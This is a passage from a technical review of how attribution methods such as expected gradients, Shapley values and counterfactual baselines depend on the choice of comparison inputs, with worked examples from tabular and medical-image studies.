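These differences lead to very different results on a linear model. Because the noise averages to zero, the expected gradients score for every pixel approaches 0 as the number of draws grows, while SmoothGrad gives each pixel its coefficient times its value. SmoothGrad describes how the model behaves around an image, and its scores need not add up to the difference between the model's output for that image and its output for any baseline.

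Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, offer a possible explanation for why weak noise seems to work better than strong noise in both methods. Weak noise keeps every pixel at a small and similar distance from its baseline value, so no pixel gets a large score merely for being far away, and averaging evens out the remaining differences. They do not test this explanation separately.

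### Scores that cancel

Averaging can hide a feature's effects when they cancel out, and the average income in the linear model is a mild case of this. If a feature raises the output relative to half of the baselines and lowers it by the same amount relative to the other half, its mean score is zero, the same as for a feature the model never uses.

Merrick and Taly found that averaging hid the effect of the hour in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from the hour, temperature, humidity, season and whether it is a working day. They explained a prediction of 210 rentals for nine o'clock on a May evening. The average prediction over the whole dataset was 151. The mean score was 47 rentals for temperature and 3 for the hour, so a reader would conclude that the hour hardly mattered. But the hour had the largest absolute score of the five features in more than 60 percent of the single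 comparisons.

The researchers sorted the comparisons into five groups with similar scores. The hour's score averaged +140 against 27.6 percent of the baselines, whose average prediction was only 28 rentals, and −247 against another 10.5 percent, whose average prediction was 375. The signs presumably differ because nine in the evening is much busier than the middle of the night and much quieter than rush hour. In the other three groups, the hour's average scores were +31, −57 and −86. The positive and negative scores nearly cancelled in the overall mean.

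More data does not fix this. With the full test set, the 95 percent confidence interval for the hour's mean score was 0.0 to 5.1, so the mean really is small.

The mean correctly shows that, for this model, nine in the evening is close to an average hour, which may be exactly what someone planning how many bicycles to put out wants to know. But the hour can strongly affect the model's predictions even when the mean is small.

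### Sorting the comparisons into groups

Merrick and Taly exposed the pattern using k-means clustering, which places each item in the group whose centre is nearest. They clustered the scores rather than the baselines, so two baselines fall into the same group if they lead to similar explanations. The scores in each group then have a small spread, and their mean is a fair summary.

Their second case comes from Adult Income, a dataset for predicting whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They picked a person who had a very high level of education but a low predicted chance of a high income, and computed the scores against the whole dataset and within five groups:

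| Baselines | Share | Average prediction | Relationship | Capital gain | Education | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 100% | 0.24 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Group 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| Group 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Group 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.04 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
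| Group 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| Group 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.47 | −0.14 | 0.03 |

In each row, the average prediction and the five scores add up to 0.06, the model's prediction for this person. The rows all explain that same prediction and differ only in the people used for comparison.

Education's mean score is only −0.01 because its effects against different groups nearly cancel, as the hour's did. It raised the prediction by 0.08 against group 4 but lowered it by 0.15 against group 1 and by 0.47 against the small group 5.

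Averaging also hides the effect of capital gain, but by dilution rather than cancellation. Capital gain's score is −0.70 against group 3, whose members have large capital gains and an average prediction of 0.99, and close to zero against everyone else. Group 3 is only 4.4 percent of the data, so the −0.70 shrinks to −0.03 in the overall mean. More than half of the baselines are in group 2, whose members resemble the explained person and get almost the same prediction. Comparisons with them do little to explain why the prediction is low, and they pull every mean score towards zero.

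The groups depend on how many the analyst chooses. Merrick and Taly picked five arbitrarily, having seen that more groups give a more precise picture but take longer to read. One group would give the plain mean, and as many groups as baselines would give the full list of comparisons. Clustering also needs at least a few hundred scores per feature for a group as small as 2.1 percent to contain more than a handful of baselines.

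### Reporting more than the mean

Merrick and Taly advise treating the mean as one summary of a distribution of scores and checking that it is a good one before relying on it. At the least, they recommend plotting the scores and reporting the variance and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values). Either measure would have revealed the spread in the hour's scores, which ranged over hundreds of rentals around a mean of 3.

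This advice is easy to follow with random-baseline Shapley if the program has kept the score for each baseline. It is harder with expected gradients, because each draw uses the gradient at one random point on the line between a baseline and the input. The spread of the draws therefore mixes differences between baselines with differences along each line. Seeing how the explanation varies across baselines requires computing the full integrated gradients for each one, which is the extra computation that the merged formula was designed to avoid.

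Another option is to drop the signs before averaging. *AtP* (2024) does this for components inside language models. The method estimates a component's effect for many pairs of an original and an altered prompt, and it averages the magnitudes of the effects because positive and negative ones frequently cancel. To measure how badly they do, the paper defines a cancellation ratio:

1 − |sum of the effects| / sum of the |effects|

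The cancellation ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. The group averages for the bicycle model imply that the hour's scores have a mean magnitude of at least 95 rentals. Their mean is 3, so the ratio is about 0.97 or higher.

Magnitudes show that a feature matters but not in which direction, and they no longer add up to a difference in output. Researchers who want a feature's importance over a whole dataset often average absolute scores over many explained inputs. Hentschel points out that they can take the absolute value before or after averaging over the baselines, and does it afterwards so that the summary still describes the same attribution. For the single bicycle prediction, taking it afterwards would give the hour a magnitude of 3 instead of 95 or more, because positive and negative scores cancel. This cancellation is less of a problem over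 a whole dataset, because most comparisons would give the hour's score the same sign when the explained input is at three in the morning or at rush hour.

### Does averaging only move the choice?

Averaging over baselines requires choosing a distribution of baselines instead of a single one. Sturmfels and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, asking, "Have we simply postponed the problem?" For example, averaging over solid black, white and grey baselines means that black pixels can receive attribution, but someone still has to justify using those three colours rather than red or green.

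Their answer is to use the training distribution. Supervised learning already assumes that training data and future data come from a common source, so using that source to represent an unknown value adds no new assumption. This makes the training data a natural default, but somebody still collected it, and the mover's score of 0.05 for being male came directly from the make-up of the applicant pool. Erion and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that their method avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline.

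Deng and colleagues argue, more modestly, that averaging lowers the chance that a single biased baseline dominates the result. This holds if different baselines err in different directions, as random images do, but not if they share a bias. For example, if every baseline in a loan dataset has a diploma, an applicant's diploma will score zero however many baselines the program draws.

Merrick and Taly accept that someone must still choose the baselines, and argue that the person who wants the explanation should do so openly. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the alternative they have in mind determines the comparison. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know what separated it from an A−, so the baselines should be essays that got an A−. Hentschel likewise holds that the question determines the distribution of baselines. Martino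 and Tschiatschek cite a similar choice in particle physics, where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros.

The clearer the question, the fewer baselines fit it. "Why is this prediction higher or lower than usual?" is vague because "usual" could refer to all the data or only to cases with a typical prediction. In Hentschel's model both groups have a mean output of 2, so the scores for the input (0, 0.5) add up to −0.5 either way. Averaging over all the data gives the two features scores of −1 and 0.5. Averaging over only the cases with a typical prediction gives roughly −0.56 and 0.06, which makes the second feature almost irrelevant instead of important.

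Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, object that expected gradients counts every baseline equally, so poor baselines dilute the good ones. For each image they explain, they compute integrated gradients from several baselines. For each baseline, they then count how many of the top-scoring pixels they must mask before the network's output falls to a set fraction of its original value. The fewer pixels this takes, the more weight the baseline gets. The weighted average scores add up to the network's output for the image minus the weighted mean of its outputs for the baselines.

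On seven image networks, the weighted average did better than the equal one by 19 to 36 percent on a test that deletes the top-scoring pixels and measures how fast the output drops. Some of that gain is built in, because the weights favor nearly the same thing the test measures. The gains were smaller, from 6 to 19 percent, on a second test that measures overlap. Both averages used a set of six artificial baselines, such as black, white and random pixels, so the comparison doesn't show how the weighting would fare against an average over real photographs.

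The weights also change between explained images, so two images with the same output can have different totals just because the algorithm weighted the baselines differently. A person comparing the two explanations would have to know both sets of weights to notice.

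## From which distribution should the comparison inputs be drawn?

To compute Shapley values over many baselines, a program has to fill in the absent features each time it evaluates the model. It can copy values from the data in several ways or choose them without regard to the data. If the features are correlated, the scores depend on the method, and researchers disagree about which method is right because they want attributions for different purposes.

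### Four ways to fill in absent features

Take the moving company's hiring model, whose two features are sex and lifting ability. There are four common ways to choose values for the features that are absent:

- Whole-record draws pick a past applicant at random and copy all the absent features from that person. The copied values fit one another but may not fit the features that are present.
- Column-by-column draws pick a new applicant for every absent feature, so the copied values may not fit one another either.
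- Uniform draws give every possible value the same probability, however rare it is in the data.
- Conditional draws pick only among applicants who match the explained input on the present features.

The first three all give random-baseline Shapley with different reference distributions, while conditional draws give conditional Shapley. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two coincide if the features are independent, so the dispute concerns correlated features.

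The company's applicant pool contains no women who lift well. Merrick and Taly computed scores for a man who lifts well under two models, one that recommends every man regardless of lifting and one that recommends only men who lift well.

| Draws | Sex-only model: male | Sex-only model: lifting | Two-feature model: male | Two-feature model: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
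| Whole-record | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Column-by-column | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Under conditional draws, lifting scores 0.05 in a model that ignores it. The sex-only model recommends every man and no woman, and 90 percent of the applicants are men, so its average output is 0.9. If the program adds lifting first, it keeps only applicants who lift well. They are all men, so the average rises to 1 and lifting gets the whole 0.1 increase. If the program adds sex first, sex gets the 0.1. Each feature's average over the two orders is 0.05, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model relies equally on sex and lifting.

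Uniform draws give the most intuitive scores here, because they give equal credit to two features that the second model uses in the same way. On real data, though, most of the comparison inputs they produce can be very unusual people. For the low income prediction in the Adult Income example, uniform draws gave capital gain a score of −0.79 and no other feature more than 0.04 in either direction. Over 90 percent of the people in that dataset have no capital gain, including the person whose prediction Merrick and Taly were explaining. But a uniform draw over a range of amounts is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every baseline had a capital gain. The average prediction was 0.82 over the baselines and 0.24 over the real data.

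Switching between whole-record and column-by-column draws changed the scores much less, by no more than 0.02 for any feature in the same example. For the bicycle prediction, temperature's score was 47 rentals with whole-record draws, 50 with column-by-column draws and 60 with uniform draws.

### When no two records match

Conditional draws need records that match the explained input, and there may not be any others. Sundararajan and Najmi analyse the most direct version, which keeps the training records that agree exactly with the explained input on the present features and averages the model's outputs for them. Suppose that the explained input is in the training data and that none of its values occurs in any other record, as can easily happen with precise measurements. Once a single feature is present, the only matching record is the explained input itself. Whichever feature arrives first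 therefore gets the entire difference from the average output, and the rest get nothing. Every feature is first equally often, so with n features each one scores

φᵢ = (f(x) − E[f(x′)]) / n

All the features get the same score, however the model uses them.

Sundararajan and Najmi tested conditional Shapley on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. Their linear model used only three of the features, but the method also gave nonzero scores to the other seven. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten scores were identical.

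One remedy is to accept near matches. The researchers tried counting two values as equal if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other, but the scores changed with the width, and they found no clear way to choose it. Another remedy is to fit a smooth distribution, such as a multivariate normal, and draw from it. The equal scores therefore result from exact matching rather than from conditional draws in general, but each remedy adds an assumption that affects the scores.

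Some odd results remain even if the distribution is known exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi give the model f(x, y) = 100x + y, with three equally likely inputs: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (1, 0), the score of y is about 16.1. At (1, 1), where y and the output are both higher by 1, the score of y is about −7.9. The score mostly measures what y indicates about x, and y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, which makes the output high, while y = 1 can also occur with x = 0.

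### Faithful to the model or faithful to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that conditional draws confuse observing a value with setting it. They treat the model as a small causal system in which the values entered into the program are the causes and the output is the effect. Learning that an applicant lifts well makes it more likely that the applicant is a man. Typing "lifts well" into the form doesn't change the entry for sex. Causal theory writes "do" for setting a value, and the value of a group S of features becomes

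v(S) = E[f | do(x_S)] = E[f(features in S from x, all others from x′)]

with x′ drawn from the data. Setting some inputs breaks their link to the remaining ones but leaves the links among the remaining ones intact. The argument therefore favours whole-record draws over column-by-column draws as well as over conditional ones. It also needs no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world.

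The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined its scores with conditional draws and then approximated them with independent ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the scores should have been defined with independent draws. Software has largely adopted independent draws. For example, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use them by default.

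Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models, including some fitted to smartphone motion data, and defined a feature's true score as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Independent draws gave scores much closer to this than conditional draws did. But random-baseline Shapley computes exactly this formula for a linear model, so defining the true score this way already favored independent draws.

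The main objection to independent draws is that they produce off-distribution inputs. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional draws for risk management because, with independent draws, the model is evaluated on feature combinations that never occur. Highly correlated features can then get implausibly large scores.

In the movers example, a third model could recommend anyone who is male or lifts well. The pool contains no women who lift well, so this model agrees with the sex-only model on every actual applicant. With whole-record draws, the man who lifts well gets 0.10 for sex and 0 for lifting under the sex-only model, but 0.05 for each under the third model. This difference comes entirely from how the models treat women who lift well. With conditional draws, he gets 0.05 for each feature under both models.

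Someone checking for discrimination would want to know that one model rejects strong women and the other accepts them, but conditional draws cannot reveal this difference. However, if a company had trained either model on this pool, the training data would not have determined its output for strong women. The scores from independent draws would then depend partly on outputs that training left to chance and that have never affected a real applicant.

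*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither independent nor conditional draws are right in general. Independent draws are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional draws are true to the data because they spread credit over features that carry the same information. For the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where every feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, independent draws give scores of 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 and x₁ is independent of both, conditional draws give 1, 2.4 and 2.6. As the correlation approaches 1, the last two scores both approach 2.5, although the coefficients are still 2 and 3.

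Credit for an unused feature is sometimes informative. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but conditional Shapley gave it credit because it correlates with the features the model did use. In the same way, a lender could learn that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature the lender had deliberately left out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

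Adding body mass index to the list of features took credit from the others, lowering their scores even though the model had not changed. The same thing happens in an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, where the model squares one feature, y, and the explained output is 22.5 above average. If y is the only feature on the list, it scores 22.5. If the list also includes an unused feature x, and the explained input's values of both are unique, each scores 11.25. Anyone reporting conditional scores therefore has to justify the list of features as well as the distribution.

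In the first of two experiments supporting their view, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to predict defaults on loans from Lending Club, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by score and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking from independent draws than when they followed the one from conditional draws. This result was guaranteed because the model is linear in the log odds of default, the quantity they measured, so an independent score equals the change caused by setting that feature to its average. The experiment does show that conditional scores are a poor guide to which entries to change on a form, since changing a feature the model doesn't use has no effect.

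The second experiment is more informative because it tested whether the scores identified the genes that determined the response, rather than the genes the model used. It used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The researchers fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent scores. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would prefer the conditional list, because the model's choice within a correlated group can be arbitrary.

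But independent draws did about as well when the researchers replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting and tuning the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. So when the goal is to learn about the world, changing the model can be better than changing the draws. Chen and colleagues also suggest rebuilding models around independent underlying factors, which would remove the conflict, but they leave this to future work.

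Testing the scores on users has not settled the choice either. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, showed eight kinds of Shapley scores to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. None of the eight reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions. With conditional scores, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times those with no explanation, while the odds of a correct decision were almost unchanged, at 0.99 times. Users could therefore prefer conditional scores because they feel more confident, even though their decisions are no more accurate. Column-by-column draws had the highest odds of a "clear" rating, at 1.52 times the average, while the odds for uniform draws were 0.79 times the average.

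### Letting the question choose the group

Both sides of this dispute usually draw comparison inputs from the whole dataset. Merrick and Taly, who want the person asking to choose the comparison, used another model of Lending Club defaults to show how much the choice of group matters. They assumed a cutoff that accepts 15 percent of applications and explained why a borrower with a high income and a predicted risk of 0.28 was rejected. They compared this borrower first with all applicants and then with accepted applicants only.

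| Comparison group | Average prediction | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

When the borrower is compared with all applicants, recently opened accounts explain most of the difference, and credit score, income and debt appear irrelevant. When the borrower is compared with accepted applicants, those three features together score 0.07, about a third of the total. On these features, the borrower is typical of all applicants, most of whom were also rejected, but worse than those who got loans. The comparison with accepted applicants is therefore more useful for advising the borrower.

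An even narrower group might suit the borrower better. In the essay-grading example, Merrick and Taly compare a B+ with the essays one grade up rather than all essays. By the same reasoning, a rejected borrower should be compared with applicants who were only just accepted, since a borrower doesn't have to match the safest borrowers to meet the cutoff.

The study of fraud analysts included a similar method, which took its baselines from cases with particular model outputs. It concentrated its scores on fewer features than any other method, but its scores changed the most when the input changed slightly. The odds that participants rated it "clear" were 0.68 times the average. This is weak evidence against contrastive questions, because the study was blinded and every method used the same display, so participants weren't told which group a case was being compared with. Without that information,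 they were likely to find the explanation confusing.

A contrastive question determines whom to compare the borrower with, but it leaves part of the earlier dispute open because the program still has to combine some of the borrower's values with some of an accepted applicant's. With independent draws, the combination may describe a person who could not exist, such as someone with a very low income and an enormous loan.

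### Weighting and constructing baselines

Images often have no natural comparison group. Nothing in the question "Why did the network label this photograph a bird?" determines which other pictures to use. Two methods are designed to solve this automatically, one by weighting a given set of baselines and the other by building a new set for each input.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give the exact rule in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, another version of their paper on weighting baselines. A baseline's weight is inversely proportional to the number of top-scoring pixels that must be masked to halve the network's output. If three baselines have counts of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A binary search finds each count quickly if masking more pixels always lowers the output, but that isn't guaranteed. The masked pixels also need a neutral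 replacement value, so the procedure for judging baselines itself relies on a fixed baseline.

The paper proves that the weighted average varies less than the equal one, assuming that each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the scores from that baseline. The pixel count doesn't ensure this. Since each baseline has a single weight for all pixels, the assumption can hold for every pixel only if the ratio of variances between any two baselines is the same for every pixel.

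The researchers also tried discarding the worst baselines. In their comparison of six networks, this made almost no difference. For ResNet50, the deletion score, where lower is better, went from 0.02879 to 0.02870. Elsewhere in the paper, the same network's score falls to 0.0140 after three baselines are removed and rises slightly after five, a discrepancy the paper does not explain. Discarding baselines is supposed to save 40 to 50 percent of the computation. But each baseline's pixel count depends on ranking the pixels by the integrated gradients for that baseline, so the program has already done most of the computation before it can discard the baseline.

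In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) create baselines by pasting randomly chosen patches of the photograph being explained onto a default image, varying the number of patches. Their method, Shapley Integrated Gradients, computes integrated gradients from each mixture to the full photograph and averages the results. The mixtures are modeled on the groups in the Shapley formula, in which some features have been added and others have not.

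For the model x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a default of (0, 0), the method uses the baseline (0, 0) half of the time and (1, 0) and (0, 1) a quarter of the time each. Each feature's average score is then 0.5, the same as with baseline Shapley. In a linear model, the scores are too small. A feature scores zero whenever the baseline already contains its input value. With many features, this happens for about half of the baselines, so each score is about half of its Shapley value. Liu and colleagues accept this because they care about the relative sizes of the scores.

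The way the method chooses the number of patches is also a problem. The Shapley value gives every size of group of patches the same total weight, but the published algorithm picks a size in proportion to the weight of a single group of that size, which is far greater for very small and very large groups. With twelve patches, about 89 percent of the baselines would be either the plain default image or the photograph with one patch missing.

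In a small maze task where the researchers could calculate exact Shapley values, their method ranked the contributions more accurately than zero, mean or random baselines did. The advantage largely disappeared on photographs. When they removed the top-scoring pixels from 500 ImageNet images, the network's predictions changed about as much as they did with zero and mean baselines. Their claim of better image explanations therefore rests mainly on how the maps look, such as how closely the highlighted area follows the outline of a bird. They acknowledge that square patches are coarse, the sampling is quite random and the method could be faster. The baselines also combine patches of photograph with filler, and the network is unlikely to have been trained on such images.

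## Should a counterfactual be generated for each input?

A generative model, which learns from examples to produce new images, can supply a more realistic baseline than a photograph with some parts replaced by filler. For each input to be explained, the model generates a realistic counterfactual that differs from the original only in what matters to the question, for example the same brain scan without the tumor. An attribution method such as integrated gradients then uses this counterfactual as the baseline.

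Pixels that match a black baseline score zero even if they matter to the prediction, such as the black parts of a killer whale. If the baseline is instead the same scan with the tumor removed, the matching pixels are healthy tissue, and zero is roughly the score that someone asking about the tumor wants for them.

### A close member of another class

In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) wanted to explain why a classifier chose one class rather than a particular other one. Apples and oranges are both round, so an answer to "why apple and not orange?" should point to the fruit's colour, not its shape. A black baseline is little help here because, in their tests, the scores it produced hardly changed when they chose a different class for comparison.

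The ideal baseline, on their account, is the realistic image of the other class closest to the one being explained. The training data may not contain a close one. For photographs of house numbers, the nearest training image of the other class was 5.94 units away on average, while their generated baselines were 3.42 away. For handwritten digits, which vary less, the two distances were almost equal.

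Their generator is part of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. In symbols, they look for the image x′ that minimises

‖x − x′‖ − log R(x′) − log S(x′)

where R is the probability that x′ is a real image and S is the probability that the explained classifier gives to the other class. Training approximates this as follows:

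1. The generator takes a training image and a target class and produces an altered image.
2. The second network judges whether the altered image looks real.
3. The classifier, with its weights frozen, judges whether the image belongs to the target class.
4. A similarity penalty grows with the pixel differences from the original.
5. The generator translates the altered image back, and a further penalty grows with the differences between the result and the original.

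The generator's weights change so as to reduce the weighted sum of these penalties.

Step 3 makes the baseline depend on the classifier. When the researchers instead trained a GAN with its own component for classifying images, the baselines looked similar, but the attribution maps stayed the same after they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers. Those maps showed how the classes differ in general, regardless of what the classifier had learned. Step 4 also matters, because without it a red digit could turn into a green one.

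To measure the results, Shih and colleagues used images made by pasting a pizza or a stop sign onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest, with each combination as its own class. When two classes share either the object or the scene, the scores should fall on the part that differs. The table gives the average size of the scores in the shared area divided by their average size in the area that differs, so lower is better.

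| Baseline for integrated gradients | Classes differ in the object | Classes differ in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the other class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Many training images of the other class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

The generated baseline is the best in both columns, but in the second it is only slightly better than an average of real images. Its ratio in that column is also above 1, so pixels of the shared object still scored slightly higher than pixels of the scene, which distinguishes the classes.

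On two other tests, which alter one pixel at a time, the average did better than GANMEX with integrated gradients on all three datasets the researchers tried. For house numbers, the average scored 0.548 on one of these tests and GANMEX scored 0.270 (higher is better). When the researchers altered the 100 top-scoring pixels together, GANMEX did better on digits and house numbers, and the average did better on small photographs.

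### The same scan without the disease

Realistic baselines matter especially in medicine because some diseases show up as a missing signal. In a recording of the pressure along the oesophagus during a swallow, for example, low pressure can be the symptom. A baseline of zeros is close to these low values, so they receive little attribution. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, therefore call for "semantic missingness", which means that the baseline should contain no evidence of the disease, be clinically plausible and stay close to the scan being explained.

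The researchers generate a healthy-looking baseline for each diseased scan in two ways. The first uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and reconstructs the image from it. The program encodes the diseased scan, then adjusts the code by gradient descent to raise the probability the classifier assigns to the decoded image being healthy. It stops when that probability reaches 99 percent or after 50 steps, and uses the last decoded image as the baseline. To keep the baseline close to the original scan, the researchers rely on starting from the scan's own code and stopping early, without adding a penalty for differences between the two images.

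The second way uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise a little at a time. The program adds enough noise to the diseased scan to blur the disease but not the overall anatomy, and the model then removes the noise while steering the image towards the healthy class. Finally, the program pulls weakly changed areas back towards the original. None of these steps uses the classifier.

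Both methods can generate many counterfactuals instead of one. With the autoencoder, the program randomly draws 50 codes near the final one and decodes each. With the diffusion model, it repeats the process 50 times with fresh noise. In either case, it then computes expected gradients using the 50 images.

Geiger and colleagues tested the baselines on 80 swallowing recordings, 263 chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung and 277 brain scans with tumors. Each image came with an outline of the diseased region. The table shows the share of the total attribution that fell outside the outline.

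| Baseline | Swallowing | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy training images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One counterfactual, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 50 counterfactuals, autoencoder | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| One counterfactual, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
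| 50 counterfactuals, diffusion | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The counterfactuals work better than an all-zero baseline on every dataset. They also work better than real healthy images, which show other patients' anatomy, so a baseline from the right class is not enough, and closeness to the explained scan seems to help. But on X-rays a blurred copy of the scan does about as well as the autoencoder, and even the best baseline leaves most of the attribution outside the outline.

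The outlines also mark where the disease is, which may not be the area the classifier relies on. The researchers ran tests that delete high-scoring pixels and measure how the classifier's confidence changes. As a check, they included a map confined to the outline, and it did not reliably score among the best. They concluded that the classifier may use information outside the outline, or that deleting pixels may distort its output, and they set these tests aside. If the first explanation is right, a map that stays inside the outline omits some of the information the classifier uses.

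They also offer two theorems. The first says that if the baseline differs from the scan only in the diseased pixels, every other pixel scores zero. This follows at once from the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in integrated gradients. The second concerns imperfect counterfactuals. If CF is the perfect one and b is any baseline, then for a sufficiently smooth classifier

‖IG(x, b) − IG(x, CF)‖ ≤ C × ‖b − CF‖

where C depends on how steep and how curved the classifier is. A closer baseline therefore has a smaller worst-case error, though its actual error may be larger. Suppose a model ignores one feature. A baseline that is far off on that feature alone gives perfect scores, and a much closer baseline that is slightly off on a feature the model uses does not.

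An experiment supports the practical claim better than the theorem does. The researchers pasted tumor-like shapes into healthy brain scans, so they had the perfect counterfactual for each image, and trained a new classifier. As they moved the baseline from the perfect counterfactual to the generated ones and then to zeros, the scores gradually got worse.

### Baselines from the input's own neighbourhood

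Real images can also be close to the input in the sense that the model gives them similar outputs. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) sort the training images into seven or nine groups by model output. They then find the explained image's group and average integrated gradients over representative images from it.

Yang and colleagues motivate this with a model that computes x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at the input (1.5, 1.5), and of 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The ranking reverses, although the same formula applies at both inputs, because the line from zero crosses the region where the other formula holds. A baseline in the same region as the input avoids this, and Yang and colleagues say the scores are then in the ratio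 3 to 1.

That ratio holds only if the baseline is equally far from the input on both features. With the baseline (1.4, 1.1), which is in the same region, the scores at (1.5, 1.5) are 0.3 and 0.4. A neighbouring baseline removes the influence of distant regions, but the scores still depend on which neighbour is chosen.

On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the method did better than integrated gradients from a black image and expected gradients over the whole training set. When the researchers inserted the top-scoring pixels first, one network recovered its output fastest with the local baselines, which scored 0.547, against 0.526 for expected gradients and 0.489 for the black image. In the matching deletion test, where lower is better, the local baselines scored 0.257, almost the same as expected gradients at 0.259. The plain gradient, which uses no baseline, scored best at 0.175.

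A local baseline comes from images in the same group as the input, which have similar outputs. The scores therefore add up to a small difference and explain why the model treats the input slightly differently from other images like it. A person who wants to know why a scan was diagnosed as cancer needs a counterfactual, which is a baseline with a different diagnosis.

### What the generator leaves unchanged

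Features that the generator leaves unchanged score zero, even if the classifier relies on them. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier has learned to look for a hospital's label in the corner of the image, because most of that hospital's patients were seriously ill. If the generator makes the lung look healthy but leaves the label unchanged, the label scores zero.

Checking the classifier's output at the baseline catches some of these failures. If the classifier relies on the label alone, repairing the lung doesn't change the output, which shows that the counterfactual has failed. But the classifier may give the diagnosis only when both signs are present, like the model that multiplies its two features. Repairing the lung then changes the diagnosis, so the lung gets all the credit and the label gets none, even though removing the label would also have changed the diagnosis.

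Some of these zeros are correct when the question is about two named classes. An apple's roundness, for example, doesn't explain why it isn't an orange. But an auditor looking for unexpected influences can't learn about them from these zeros.

### Errors of the generator

A generated counterfactual can change things that have nothing to do with the question. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that generating counterfactuals means using one black box to explain another. They tested a GAN and a diffusion model on brain scans and skin photographs, turning images that the classifier called healthy into ones it called diseased. The GAN's images resembled one another far more than the originals did. On brain scans, the pixel-by-pixel distance between each GAN image and its original was greater than the distance between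 99 percent of the pairs of images in the dataset. The diffusion model sometimes produced what looked like a different sample. The researchers used the default training settings for both models, so better tuning might have helped.

Their alternative needs no generator. It finds the most similar image that the classifier labels as diseased and extracts a small set of pixels that is enough for that classification. It then shifts a small patch of the healthy image towards those pixel values until the classification changes. This worked for 85 percent of the brain scans within a fairly small perceptual distance. The method still uses a fixed baseline, though, because it finds the important pixels by covering the rest of the image with a constant, typically zero.

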